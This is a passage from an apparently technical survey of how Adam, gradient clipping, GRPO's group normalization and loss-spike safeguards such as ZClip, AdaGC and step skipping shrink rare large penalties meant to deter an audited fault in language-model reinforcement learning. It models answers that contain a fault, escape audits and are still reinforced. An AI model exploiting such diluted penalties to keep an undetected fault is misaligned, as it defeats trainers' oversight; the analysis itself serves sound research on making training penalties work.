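The noise has finite variance at a = 2, the mildest case in the paper's framework, but may have infinite variance below 2. Unclipped Adam can fail even at a = 2. The paper constructs a smooth, convex problem on which Adam, started far from the solution with β2 = 1 − 1/T, needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/δ.

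With clipping, the required number of steps grows far more slowly, only with powers of the logarithm of 1/δ. Chezhegov and colleagues prove this for a version of Adam that divides the whole gradient by one number instead of scaling each weight's gradient separately. For the usual separate scaling, their proof covers a version without momentum that divides by the second moment from the previous step. They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, on two language tasks, and Adam performed much better with clipping when the gradient noise was heavy-tailed.

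Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, compare Adam with SGD, neither of them clipped. They assume a smooth loss that can't fall without limit, gradients that are correct on average, and noise with bounded variance, so they leave out the case of infinite variance. Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared gradient over T steps of Adam is at most of order

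1/√(δT)

For any fixed step size, there is a problem on which SGD's error is at least on the order of 1/(δ√T) with probability δ. According to these formulas, cutting the risk of a failed run from one in ten to one in a thousand at the same accuracy takes about 100 times as many steps with Adam and about 10,000 times as many with SGD on its worst problem.

The two papers are compatible. A bound of 1/√δ still grows as a power of 1/δ, so Adam's normalization gives better protection than SGD but less than normalization combined with clipping. The papers also measure success differently, with Chezhegov and colleagues using the final loss in their negative result and Jin and colleagues using the average gradient during the run.

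Jin and colleagues trace Adam's advantage to the same property that limits a penalty. With β2 close to 1, the total squared movement of a weight is roughly proportional to a sum of terms of the form

gₜ² / (v₀ + g₁² + … + gₜ²)

where v₀ is the starting value of the second moment. The current gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so no term can exceed 1, however large the gradient is. The whole sum grows only with the logarithm of the total squared gradient. In SGD the squared gradients add up without any division, so one extreme value can dominate the run.

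Neither result guarantees that a rare penalty keeps its weight at ordinary settings. Both papers treat the penalty as part of the true average gradient, so a run that converges has balanced it correctly against the gain from the fault. But the negative result and the explanation of Adam's advantage both use a memory about as long as the run. For a run of T = 100,000 steps, β2 = 1 − 1/T is 0.99999. Adam scales penalties and ordinary gradients almost equally at that value, but not at β2 = 0.95.

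### Scale that disappears with the reward

All of this assumes that the penalty's size affects the gradient, which it doesn't if the training program has already removed information about that size from the reward.

Early work on agents learning Atari games clipped the rewards to a fixed range. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) explains that clipping lets one algorithm learn many games whose scores differ greatly in size, but can lead to qualitatively different behavior. If the range is −1 to 1, an agent has no reason to prefer a prize of 1,000 points to one of 1 point. A penalty of 1,000 also counts the same as a penalty of 1, so to deter a fault that earns the agent 1 point, a trainer would have to catch it at least half the time.

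PopArt, the paper's replacement for reward clipping, normalizes the values that the network learns to predict and adjusts the scale during training. It matched the overall performance of clipping without restricting rewards to a fixed range. Using the same scale for all rewards preserves their ratios, so a penalty can remain 1,000 times as large as an ordinary reward.

Adaptive scales have a limit of their own, though. Suppose a program keeps a running mean μ and a running variance, gives each new reward y a weight of w, and updates both before it normalizes that reward. The distance from y to the new mean is (1 − w) · |y − μ|. The new variance is at least w(1 − w) · (y − μ)². Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance gives at most

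√((1 − w)/w)

With w = 0.001, no reward can exceed 31.6 in magnitude after normalization. Adam with β2 = 0.999 has nearly the same limit, because both methods divide a value by a running average that already includes it. As in Adam, a large value also stays in the average and shrinks the ones that follow.

### One extreme reward in a group

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation applies this kind of normalization to very few numbers. In a group of G answers, the normalized advantages add up to zero, and their squares add up to G. If one answer has advantage A, the other G − 1 advantages must add up to −A. Their squares then add up to at least A²/(G − 1), which is the value when all of them are equal. It follows that

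A² + A²/(G − 1) ≤ G, and so |A| ≤ √(G − 1)

For a group of eight, the limit is √7, or 2.65. Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G in the denominator, which lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47.

The audited answer's advantage of −2.65 in the earlier example was therefore as large as it could be. Suppose four of the eight answers are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and the audited one gets −1,000. The correct answers then have an advantage of +0.379 and the wrong ones +0.376. If the audited answer had earned 0 instead, the correct answers would have had +1 and the wrong ones −1. The penalty reduces the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers from 2 to 0.003, so the algorithm reinforces the wrong answers almost as strongly as the correct ones.

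Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove both effects for any group size G. As one reward becomes more extreme, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) in size, while the other advantages all approach 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign, so the differences among them vanish. In a second proposition, they show that if a program divides all deviations in a group by one number, and one reward grows without limit, then either that reward's advantage also grows without limit or the differences among the other answers' advantages disappear. Subtracting a median instead of the mean doesn't prevent this.

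One experiment used 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers to mathematics problems, scored by a learned reward model. In each group, one answer's reward was raised or lowered by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved rewards. At the largest change, the standard deviation within the group rose 27-fold, and the differences between the other 15 rewards shrank to 3.6 percent of their original size after rescaling. With a robust center instead of the mean, the figure was 3.5 percent.

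To fix this, Li, Tian and colleagues compress each deviation u to u/√(1 + u²) before the division. The other answers then kept 52 percent of their differences. But the compressed value never exceeds 1, so a penalty of 1,000 has hardly more effect than a penalty of 10. Their method treats an extreme reward as an error and protects the other answers from it, but it doesn't restore the weight of a large penalty that the trainer intended.

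The limit also applies to gains, which makes the division especially harmful to rare penalties. If one answer in eight has the fault, escapes the audit and earns 1 while the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +2.65. If the audit catches it, its advantage is −2.65, however large the penalty is. Bay and Yearick show that when k of G answers are correct, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. The same formula holds for any two reward values, because the normalization removes the distance between them. In groups with one faulty answer, a penalty therefore cancels exactly one undetected fault, so the trainer has to audit more than half of these answers to discourage the fault.

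### Training without the division

Several studies have tested dropping the division, though most used small or bounded rewards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text simulation and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this extra reward. Wang multiplied it by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In all three cases, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, and every run ended with a success rate of at most 1 percent. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the extra reward.

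In Wang's experiment, dividing by the standard deviation enlarged a reward that had been too small to matter. The same division cancels out the size of a large penalty. Both effects occur only when the reward or penalty accounts for most of the variation in the group. The advantages could exceed the limit for a group of four attempts because the program normalized all the steps of those attempts together, and with up to 200 values the limit rises to about 14.

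The benefit of not dividing by the standard deviation depends on the data. In *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models learned mathematics from eight answers per question. On easy problems, almost all answers soon earned the same reward, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it inflated the updates. Training was more stable and more effective without the division. On hard problems, the rewards varied more and the division made little difference.

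With rewards of only 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation is fairly harmless as long as the answers in a group don't all get the same reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that for groups of eight the standard deviation then lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. The group version scored higher in six of ten settings and the batch version in four, mostly by about half a percentage point or less. These results don't carry over to rare penalties, because a single penalty of 1,000 raises the group's standard deviation to 331.

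Dropping the division also changes which questions a model learns from. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates, very easy and very hard problems accounted for 24.7 percent of the total gradient with the division and 13.9 percent without it. In their simulated training run, the version with the division improved on the hardest problems, while the version without it stalled on them. A trainer who drops the division to preserve a rare penalty's weight may therefore have to add weight to hard problems in another way.

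Some researchers accept that drawback. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on writing and instruction following without the division, for about 800 steps each. Scores improved for all four, but the rewards lay between 0 and 1, so the training included no very large penalties, and they did not compare the results with training that used the division.

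Liu and colleagues got their best results by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With 512 answers in groups of eight, this raises the largest possible advantage for one answer from 2.65 to √(512 × 7/8), or about 21. However, the penalty also inflates the batch's standard deviation, so a reward of −1,000 shrinks the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer to 0.024 in all 64 groups.

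Even an advantage of −21 has much less effect than an ordinary step, meaning one without a penalty. In the running example, it produces a gradient of 3 × 21/512, or 0.12. On an ordinary step, the rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so each of the 51 faulty answers has an advantage of about +3, and together they produce a gradient of 0.9. One penalty of any size therefore offsets only about a seventh of an ordinary step. For penalties to balance the ordinary steps, the trainer would have to audit roughly one answer in 30, counting batches with several penalties.

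Without the division, a penalty of 1,000 keeps an advantage of about −875. This raises the gradient norm to about 5.5 if the eight gradients in the group are unrelated. Clipping then reduces the norm to 1, which again limits each penalty to the effect of about three ordinary steps. Adam's own limit matters only if the trainer removes the division and also keeps the gradient norm below the clipping threshold.

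## What do safeguards against loss spikes do to a penalty?

Developers of large language models protect long training runs against loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training loss from which a run may not recover. Besides clipping gradients at a fixed threshold, they discard data, skip individual steps or keep each gradient close to the size of recent ones. They designed these safeguards for pre-training, the first stage of training on text, and most would weaken a rare penalty more than clipping at a fixed threshold does.

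*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 65-billion-parameter model that needed 30 extra days of training because of loss spikes. Many safeguards monitor the gradient norm because it often jumps sharply before the loss does. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes this pattern in an earlier model. A penalty that raises the norm 20-fold would trigger these safeguards.

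### Gradients that shrink below ε

In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) studied four language models with 7 to 546 billion parameters, all trained with β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The two smallest had no spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the largest had many spikes.

In their explanation, the early layers learn useful features and then receive very small gradients. Around two of the spikes in the largest model, four layers had gradient norms below ε. Adam's denominator then consists mostly of ε, so the weights in these layers almost stop moving. Because the weights barely change and the batches are large, successive gradients are similar. The ratio m/√v, which normally varies around zero, moves close to +1 or −1 for most of the layer's weights. This hardly affects the updates as long as ε dominates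 the denominator.

Eventually a batch requires different early features, and the layer's gradients rise above ε. Every weight in the layer then moves by almost a full learning rate in the same step, whether its gradient is tiny or large, so the step's direction is only weakly related to the one that would lower the loss. The next gradients are even larger, and the loss climbs. As the gradients grow, they also begin to fluctuate and become less similar. In the largest model, the loss usually recovered within about a dozen steps.

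A rare penalty could set off this process. Suppose an early layer has ordinary gradients of 10⁻⁹ and a penalty produces gradients of 10⁻⁶. At β2 = 0.95, an ordinary step moves each weight by 0.09 times the learning rate, and the step with the penalty moves it by 0.42 times the learning rate. But Molybog and colleagues argue that a large gradient is dangerous only if the optimizer is already in the vulnerable state, and that a jump in the gradient norm causes no chain reaction when m/√v has its normal bell-shaped distribution. Their evidence comes from snapshots of training runs, and they note that only runs with another optimizer, such as SGD, could confirm that Adam is the cause.

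### A second moment that lags behind

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* traces spikes to the slow response of the second moment v. The argument begins with plain gradient descent on a surface of curvature λ. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. Adam divides the gradient by √v, and momentum dampens the effect of curvature, so the condition for stability becomes (leaving out ε and the bias corrections)

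(1 − β1)/(1 + β1) · λ/√v < 2/η

The left side is the preconditioned curvature, which tends to rise as training succeeds because smaller gradients reduce v. With β1 = 0.9 and a curvature of 1, the preconditioned curvature reaches the limit when η/√v equals 38. In experiments on the loss ½θ², spikes began at nearly this ratio regardless of the learning rate.

Crossing the limit does little harm if v responds quickly. In one run with β2 = 0.99, v kept falling for about 60 steps after the crossing because the new squared gradients, although growing, were still too small to outweigh the old average. The loss recovered only after the gradients had become large enough to raise v. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v rose immediately, and the loss only oscillated.

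The same pattern appeared in larger networks. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes, and before each one the v of its embedding and attention weights was multiplied by about 0.999, the value of β2, at every step. The largest test used a language model with 187 million parameters and 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes at β2 = 0.999 and fewer at lower values. Before a spike between steps 14,250 and 14,400, gradients in some layers shrank, and the preconditioned curvature along the gradient then exceeded 2/η. The formal proof covers only a one-parameter quadratic, so the evidence for large models comes from these experiments.

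Both accounts begin with shrinking gradients but lead to opposite advice about ε. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, perhaps to zero, so that it never suppresses a layer's updates. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, raising ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike in a small network removed the spike. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGC*, also found that lowering ε could cause spikes. A large ε makes Adam's response to a penalty more nearly proportional to the penalty's size, so raising ε would suit a trainer who relies on rare penalties.

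### Rolling back and skipping

Kumar and colleagues count more than 20 loss spikes in the training of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. According to Molybog and colleagues, its developers went back each time to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches. The spike didn't return, even when they later fed the skipped batches through the model, so the data alone had not caused it. Wang and colleagues report that even restarting a run with the same data and random seed avoided a spike, because of tiny numerical differences in the attention calculation.

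A rollback removes the entire effect of the penalty that triggers it, because training restarts from a point before the penalty and skips the batch that contained it. If penalties arrive every 20 steps, the skipped batches contain another 10 to 25 of them. PaLM's developers could return to the skipped text later, but in reinforcement learning the skipped answers would by then come from an outdated version of the model.

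Some training programs automatically skip suspicious steps. OLMo-core, the training code for the OLMo models, includes an optimizer that can skip an update if the loss or the gradient norm is too far above its recent average, by default 6 standard deviations over a window of 128 steps. Optax, a general optimization library, has a simpler rule that skips any update whose squared norm exceeds a fixed maximum.

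How a rule based on standard deviations affects penalties depends on how often they arrive. Suppose that a share q of the steps in the window contain penalties of equal size S, that the other gradients are negligible by comparison, and that the program also records the norms of skipped steps. The average norm is then qS and the standard deviation is S · √(q(1 − q)), so a new penalty lies

√((1 − q)/q)

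standard deviations above the average, whatever its size. This is below 6 only if q is more than 1/37, so at least four of the previous 128 steps must have contained a penalty. With random audits and an average of one penalty every 20 steps, about nine in ten penalties pass. With one every 196 steps, fewer than one in 100 do.

The rule would therefore stop a penalty from working as the fault became rarer. With the batch of 512 answers, an audit rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 2,000 (twice what plain SGD needs), the fault declines as long as the rule lets more than half of the penalties through. It stops declining when penalties arrive about once every 35 steps, which happens while roughly 6 percent of answers still contain the fault. If the program leaves skipped steps out of its statistics, the window never adjusts and no penalty of this size gets through.

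### Thresholds that follow recent gradients

A fixed threshold can become too loose during pre-training, because gradients often shrink as the model improves. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a typical norm that falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A gradient of 0.9 then passes a threshold of 1, although it is more than four times the usual size. Their method, ZClip, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gradient norm, with a memory of about 33 steps, and calculates

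z = (‖G‖ − μ)/σ

If z exceeds 2.5, the program shortens the gradient to a length of

μ + (2.5²/z) · σ

Above its limit, ZClip shortens larger gradients to lengths closer to the mean, so a more severe penalty moves the weights slightly less. Suppose ordinary norms in the running example average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.03. ZClip leaves a penalty gradient of norm 0.375 unchanged, but shortens one of norm 5.9, which is 187 standard deviations above the mean, to 0.301.

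ZClip also updates its statistics with the clipped norm, so very large penalties hardly raise the threshold, however often they occur. The earlier AutoClip sets its threshold at a chosen percentile of all past gradient norms, measured before clipping. Kumar and colleagues object that outliers can build up in this history, but that would help preserve a deliberate penalty. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, penalties in 5 percent of steps would eventually raise it to the size of their gradients, though penalties in 0.5 percent of steps would not.

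Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on a one-billion-parameter language model trained on 50 billion tokens of text. At a learning rate of 0.001, they counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed clipping threshold of 1, and none with ZClip or AutoClip. ZClip also had the lowest test loss, 2.18 compared with 2.33 for the fixed threshold. At a learning rate of 0.003, training succeeded with ZClip but failed with the fixed threshold, and at 0.005 it failed with both.

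AdaGC, a method from Wang and colleagues, sets a separate threshold for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer). After 100 steps of ordinary clipping, it limits the norm of each tensor's gradient to 1.04 times a running average of that tensor's clipped norms. This is meant to keep abnormal gradients out of Adam's two running averages. Wang and colleagues counted a spike whenever the loss was at least ten standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps.

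| Model | Steps | Spikes, fixed threshold | Spikes, ZClip | Spikes, AdaGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9,000 | 3 | not tested | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19,000 | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8×1B | 36,000 | 52 | not tested | 0 |
| ERNIE 10B-A1.4B | 21,000 | 2 | not tested | 0 |

For Mixtral, Wang and colleagues report 52 spikes, but the percentage they print beside that count implies about 5. Average accuracy on standard tests without worked examples rose by 1.3 to 2 percentage points on the first three models.

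AdaGC limits a penalty's gradient to about the size of an ordinary one. Unlike global norm clipping, it can also change the gradient's direction. If a penalty produces gradients 1,000 times the usual size in one tensor and normal gradients elsewhere, AdaGC shrinks only the gradient in that tensor, which may be the part that corrects the fault. When every gradient in a tensor exceeds the threshold, the threshold grows by only 0.04 percent per step, so it would take about 5,700 steps to adjust to a lasting tenfold rise in the gradients.

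The next table applies each rule to the running example, where the ordinary gradient is 0.3 and points toward the fault. The last column gives the share of steps that must contain a penalty if the trainer uses SGD.

| Safeguard | Length left of a penalty of 5.9 | Length left of a penalty of 59 | Share of steps that need a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1 | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| AdaGC | 0.312 | 0.312 | about 50% |
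| ZClip | 0.301 | 0.300 | about 50% |
| Skipping the step | 0 | 0 | no share is enough |

With ZClip or AdaGC, the trainer would have to audit about one answer in 74 instead of one in 200. Switching to Adam doesn't help, because clipping has already reduced the penalty to little more than one ordinary gradient with the opposite sign.

### A large gradient is not always an error

These rules all rely on the loss or the length of the gradient. A corrupted batch and a correct penalty can produce gradients of the same length, and then no threshold on length can separate them. ZClip clips larger gradients more strongly, which Kumar and colleagues justify by arguing that a very large gradient generally indicates noise.

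In pre-training, the loss normally counts every token equally, and nobody intends one document to have a thousand times the weight of another. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a gradient 1,000 times the usual size comes from a problem with the data, the hardware or the state of the optimizer. Discarding it loses little, since one batch is a tiny part of the training text, while a failed run can waste weeks of computing. The better test results with ZClip and AdaGC support this reasoning. A trainer who uses rare, very large penalties makes a few gradients large on purpose, so the assumption no longer holds.

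Some safeguards address the causes of spikes without changing large gradients, so they don't shrink a penalty. OLMo 2's developers changed how they set the initial weights. Wang and colleagues found that training became much more stable when they calculated a normalization layer with higher numerical precision. Such changes may not be enough by themselves. Qwen3-1.7B has extra normalization in its attention layers for stability and still had 54 spikes with a fixed threshold.

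Research on the causes of loss spikes also suggests alarms that don't depend on gradient size. In the transformer with 10 million parameters, the preconditioned curvature along the gradient stayed above 2/η for three consecutive steps at each of the seven spikes and at no other time. A large penalty in a direction of low curvature wouldn't trigger an alarm based on this threshold, but measuring curvature takes a lot of computation in models with far more than 200 million parameters. Molybog and colleagues instead propose monitoring the distribution of m/√v, and lowering ε or resetting the optimizer when the distribution splits into two groups. They report that this prevented the split in initial experiments.

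There is little evidence on whether trainers use outlier rules in reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip only in pre-training and leave reinforcement learning to future work. Wang and colleagues tested AdaGC on language-model pre-training and a model that matches images with text. The rules could still be used in reinforcement learning, and a trainer who reuses a pre-training setup may switch one on without considering its effect on penalties. Fixed-threshold clipping is already common in reinforcement learning, so the 23 percent in the table is the more likely problem in practice.

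### The conflict over β2

Lowering β2 reduces loss spikes, but it also makes rare penalties less effective. Both effects occur because v responds faster to a large gradient. At a high β2, v responds slowly, so a penalty can take effect before Adam scales it down, but an instability can also grow before Adam corrects it.

In several experiments, training was more stable with the lower value. The 187-million-parameter model is one example. Another is Wang and colleagues' Mixtral model, which had repeated spikes at β2 = 0.999 and fewer at 0.95. But a lower value isn't always better. *PowerStep* (2026) compares three values of β2 in AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, on a small and a medium-sized model.

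| β2 | Validation loss, small model | Validation loss, medium model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.969 | 2.743 |
| 0.95 | 2.950 | 2.711 |
| 0.99 | 2.940 | training collapsed |

The highest β2 gave the best result on the small model but failed on the medium one, so a value that works in a small trial may fail in the full run.

Clipping can make a high β2 safe. AdaGC removed the loss spikes in Mixtral at β2 values of both 0.999 and 0.95, and Kumar and colleagues used 0.999 in all their tests of ZClip. This doesn't solve the problem for a rare penalty, because a high β2 protects only what remains after clipping, and both methods cut the penalty to the size of an ordinary gradient before it reaches Adam.

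Update clipping limits Adam's step without changing the gradient. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) combines it with AdamW under the name StableAdamW. Like the research on preconditioned curvature, the paper attributes spikes to an out-of-date second moment. When the typical ratio of the current gradient to √v exceeds 1, StableAdamW divides the learning rate for that step by the ratio. In the paper's tests on models trained with images and text, update clipping and gradient clipping both removed the instability, but update clipping gave higher accuracy. With either kind of clipping, higher values of β2, such as 0.99, tended to do better.

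In the constant-gradient model, update clipping would preserve most of a penalty's effect. With a severity ratio of 1,000 and β2 = 0.999, it reduces the first update from 3.1 learning rates to 0.1. The total push falls only from 31.7 to 28.7 learning rates, because the full penalty has already entered m and the later updates are too small to trigger the limit. Adam still caps the total push, and the long slowdown still follows.

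Wang and colleagues argue that methods which limit updates have a flaw, because they leave Adam's running averages exposed to abnormal gradients. On Llama-2 7B, two such methods, AGC and Clippy, had 8 and 3 spikes, compared with 3 for fixed-threshold clipping and none for AdaGC. AGC and Clippy use different formulas from StableAdamW, so these results don't show whether StableAdamW's kind of update clipping would keep a large run stable while letting a rare penalty through.

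## What has been measured in reinforcement learning?

Developers tested most safeguards against large gradients in pre-training, but a few studies have examined gradients and optimizers in reinforcement learning. These studies used ordinary rewards without rare, very large penalties, so they provide only indirect evidence about such penalties. They show where extreme gradients come from, what happens when a trainer removes them, and whether language models need Adam during reinforcement learning.

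### Outlier gradients in simulated robots

Garg and colleagues trained PPO on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which virtual robots learn to move. In each round the agent collected 2,048 steps of experience, followed by 320 gradient updates on minibatches of 64 samples. Only the first update is on-policy, meaning that the network is still the one that generated the data. Each update changes the network, so the other 319 are off-policy.

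To measure how heavy the tails were, they calculated the kurtosis of the gradient norms, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They plotted its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution. With 64 samples, the fourth root can't exceed about 2.8. It reaches that value when 63 gradients are identical and the other is longer, whether ten times or a million times as long. Kurtosis therefore detects outliers but is a poor measure of how large a single one is.

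The on-policy outliers came mainly from negative advantages. Positive advantages and the critic's predictions stayed light-tailed throughout training, and the scores became only slightly more heavy-tailed. Garg and colleagues conclude that the critic is too optimistic about actions that turn out badly.

They then clipped the most negative advantages, choosing the threshold for each task that maximized performance. Clipping improved the results on five of the eight tasks and made no difference on the other three. They say this tuning may be impractical and present the test as evidence that extreme advantages can harm training.

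The result doesn't show that a trainer should clip deliberate penalties. Suppose an action scores 10, and the critic predicted 60 when the right prediction was 20. The advantage is then −50 instead of −10, and clipping it at −10 removes only the critic's error. But if an audit subtracts 1,000 from the score, the advantage is close to −1,000 even when the critic's prediction is perfect, and clipping it at −10 removes almost all of the penalty that the trainer chose.

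In off-policy updates, most of the additional outliers came from PPO's probability ratio r. The actions in these tasks follow a normal distribution, so a small change in its width is enough to produce extreme ratios. If the current distribution has standard deviation σ₁ and the old one σ₂, with σ₁ the larger, the ratio has a tail index of

σ₁² / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Only moments below this index are finite. The index is 5.8 when the new distribution is 10 percent wider than the old one, and 3.3 when it is 20 percent wider, which makes the fourth moment infinite. Without clipping, agents performed worse when Garg and colleagues increased the number of passes over each batch from 10 to 20, and training became unstable at 30. PPO's clipping rules removed much of this off-policy effect but left the extreme advantages unchanged.

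Garg and colleagues also replaced PPO's three clipping rules (for the probability ratio, the critic's loss and the gradient norm) with a robust average. They split each minibatch into eight blocks, averaged the gradients within each block and took the geometric median of the eight averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. They then passed this median to Adam. On seven tasks, this method performed much better than PPO without clipping and came close to standard PPO but did not surpass it.

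This kind of average handles a rare penalty worse than norm clipping does. In the running example with 512 answers, each of the eight blocks has 64. A penalty of 1,000 moves one block's average to about −47 and leaves the other seven near +0.3. In the one-parameter model the median stays at +0.3, so the penalty has no effect. To change the median, penalties would have to appear in at least half of the blocks, which almost never happens if only one step in 20 contains a penalty.

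The robust average is guaranteed to lie within a certain distance of the true mean, but that distance grows with the spread of the individual gradients. With a penalty of 2,000, the spread is about 60, so for 512 answers the guarantee allows an error on the order of 60/√512, or 2.7. The true mean is −0.3, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the estimate has the right sign.

### A limit on negative-advantage tokens

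When the advantage is negative, PPO's clipped objective sets no upper limit on r, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. For a penalized answer, this is the limit that matters most. The gradient's weight is r · |Â|, so a token that has become 1,000 times as likely since it was generated gets 1,000 times the weight it had then.

A dual clip closes this gap. For tokens with a negative advantage, the objective becomes

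max( min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â ), δ · Â )

With δ = 2, the objective is constant once r exceeds 2, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used this setting with a gradient-norm threshold of 1 and 8-bit AdamW, which stores the optimizer's running averages in less memory. They compared GRPO with a gradient-free search method on ten language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each GRPO step used four answers to each of 64 mathematics problems.

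Norm clipping can't replace the dual clip, because it shortens the summed gradient without changing its direction. If a step contains 100,000 tokens with weights of about 1 and unrelated gradients of equal length, their sum is about 316 times as long as one token's gradient. In the same units, a single token with r = 1,000 and an advantage of −1.73, the most negative value GRPO's normalization allows in a group of four, adds a gradient of length 1,730. After norm clipping shortens the total to 1, the step still points almost entirely in that token's direction, and the other 100,000 tokens together contribute a length of only 0.18. The dual clip would remove that token's gradient before the sum.

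Like ratio clipping, the dual clip has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, unless numerical errors make the two probabilities differ. With several updates per batch, r can also grow as the model changes.

Unlike a limit on the advantage, the dual clip leaves a deliberate penalty at full size as long as r is below 2, so a penalized token with an advantage of −1,000 can have a weight of up to 2,000. But if updates from other answers in the batch have more than doubled the token's probability, it stops contributing to the gradient, even though the model may then be moving toward the fault.

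Kulkarni and colleagues trained TinyLoRA, an adapter that changes a language model through as few as one trainable number. With one number, it is a real counterpart of the one-parameter model. They estimate the range that GRPO can reach by assuming that Adam moves each number by at most about the learning rate per step. The learning rate for a single number was 0.0005, so about 400 steps could move it by roughly 0.2 in either direction. At β2 = 0.999, an unclipped penalty of any size could push it back by at most the distance that 32 of those steps could cover.

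Their runs also show that a signal found in few groups of answers can still appear in most training steps. At the start, Llama-3.1-8B solved about 3 percent of its training problems. In 90 percent of groups, all four answers earned the same reward, so the group gave no gradient. About six of the 64 groups in each step still gave one. A larger adapter trained in the same way raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, by 18.9 points. DeepSeek-7B solved about 1 percent of its problems and had around two useful groups per step, and the same adapter raised its scores by only 2.1 to 2.4 points. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rarer signal caused the smaller gain. The signals were also rewards of ordinary size, not large penalties.

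### Training language models with plain SGD

If a language model can learn without Adam, a trainer can avoid Adam's limit on large gradients. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with plain SGD on mathematics, programming and automatically generated puzzles. It also tests RMSprop and SGD with momentum. The next table gives the average score across six tests after training on mathematics with GRPO. The limits in the table are the maximum answer lengths, in tokens, during testing.

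| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

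Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Two of the six tests have 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by about 0.6 points, which is more than SGD's 0.2-point lead on Qwen3-8B. On programming, Qwen3-1.7B did clearly better with SGD, which raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 8.7 points on average. After 500 steps on the puzzles, SGD was 0.6 to 1.5 points behind on mathematics tests. With PPO, on one competition test, it was 1.1 points behind for the larger Qwen model and 6 points behind for the smaller one.

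The tuning may have favored SGD, because Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B, from 0.001 to 10, and only one, 10⁻⁶, for AdamW. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning of language models does not require Adam.

This is encouraging for rare penalties, because SGD would keep a penalty's severity if nothing else in the training program removed it. But GRPO's normalization had already limited the advantages in most of these runs, so they don't show what SGD does with a penalty whose gradient is 1,000 times the ordinary size. Norm clipping would also limit such a gradient, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't state a clipping threshold.

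The learning-rate tests give some idea of how large a step the model could tolerate. Training reached similar rewards at the usual rate of 0.1 and at 1, fell short at 0.01, and collapsed at 10. The model therefore tolerated steps about ten times the usual length throughout training, but not a hundred times. An unclipped penalty with a severity ratio of 1,000 would produce a step as long as an ordinary one at a learning rate of 100, though only occasionally. Lowering the learning rate enough to keep that step within the tolerated range would slow ordinary learning.

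The penalty could also change far more weights than normal training does. In training on mathematics, AdamW changed about 9 percent of the weights by more than 0.00001, while SGD changed between 0.01 and 0.06 percent by that much. Most weights barely changed over an entire SGD run, so one update 1,000 times the usual size could change more of them than all the other updates combined.

### How large and how noisy are the gradients?

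Mukherjee and colleagues also recorded AdamW's state at step 50, with β2 = 0.999. These figures provide a check on two assumptions in the earlier calculations, about the length of the ordinary gradient and the amount of noise.

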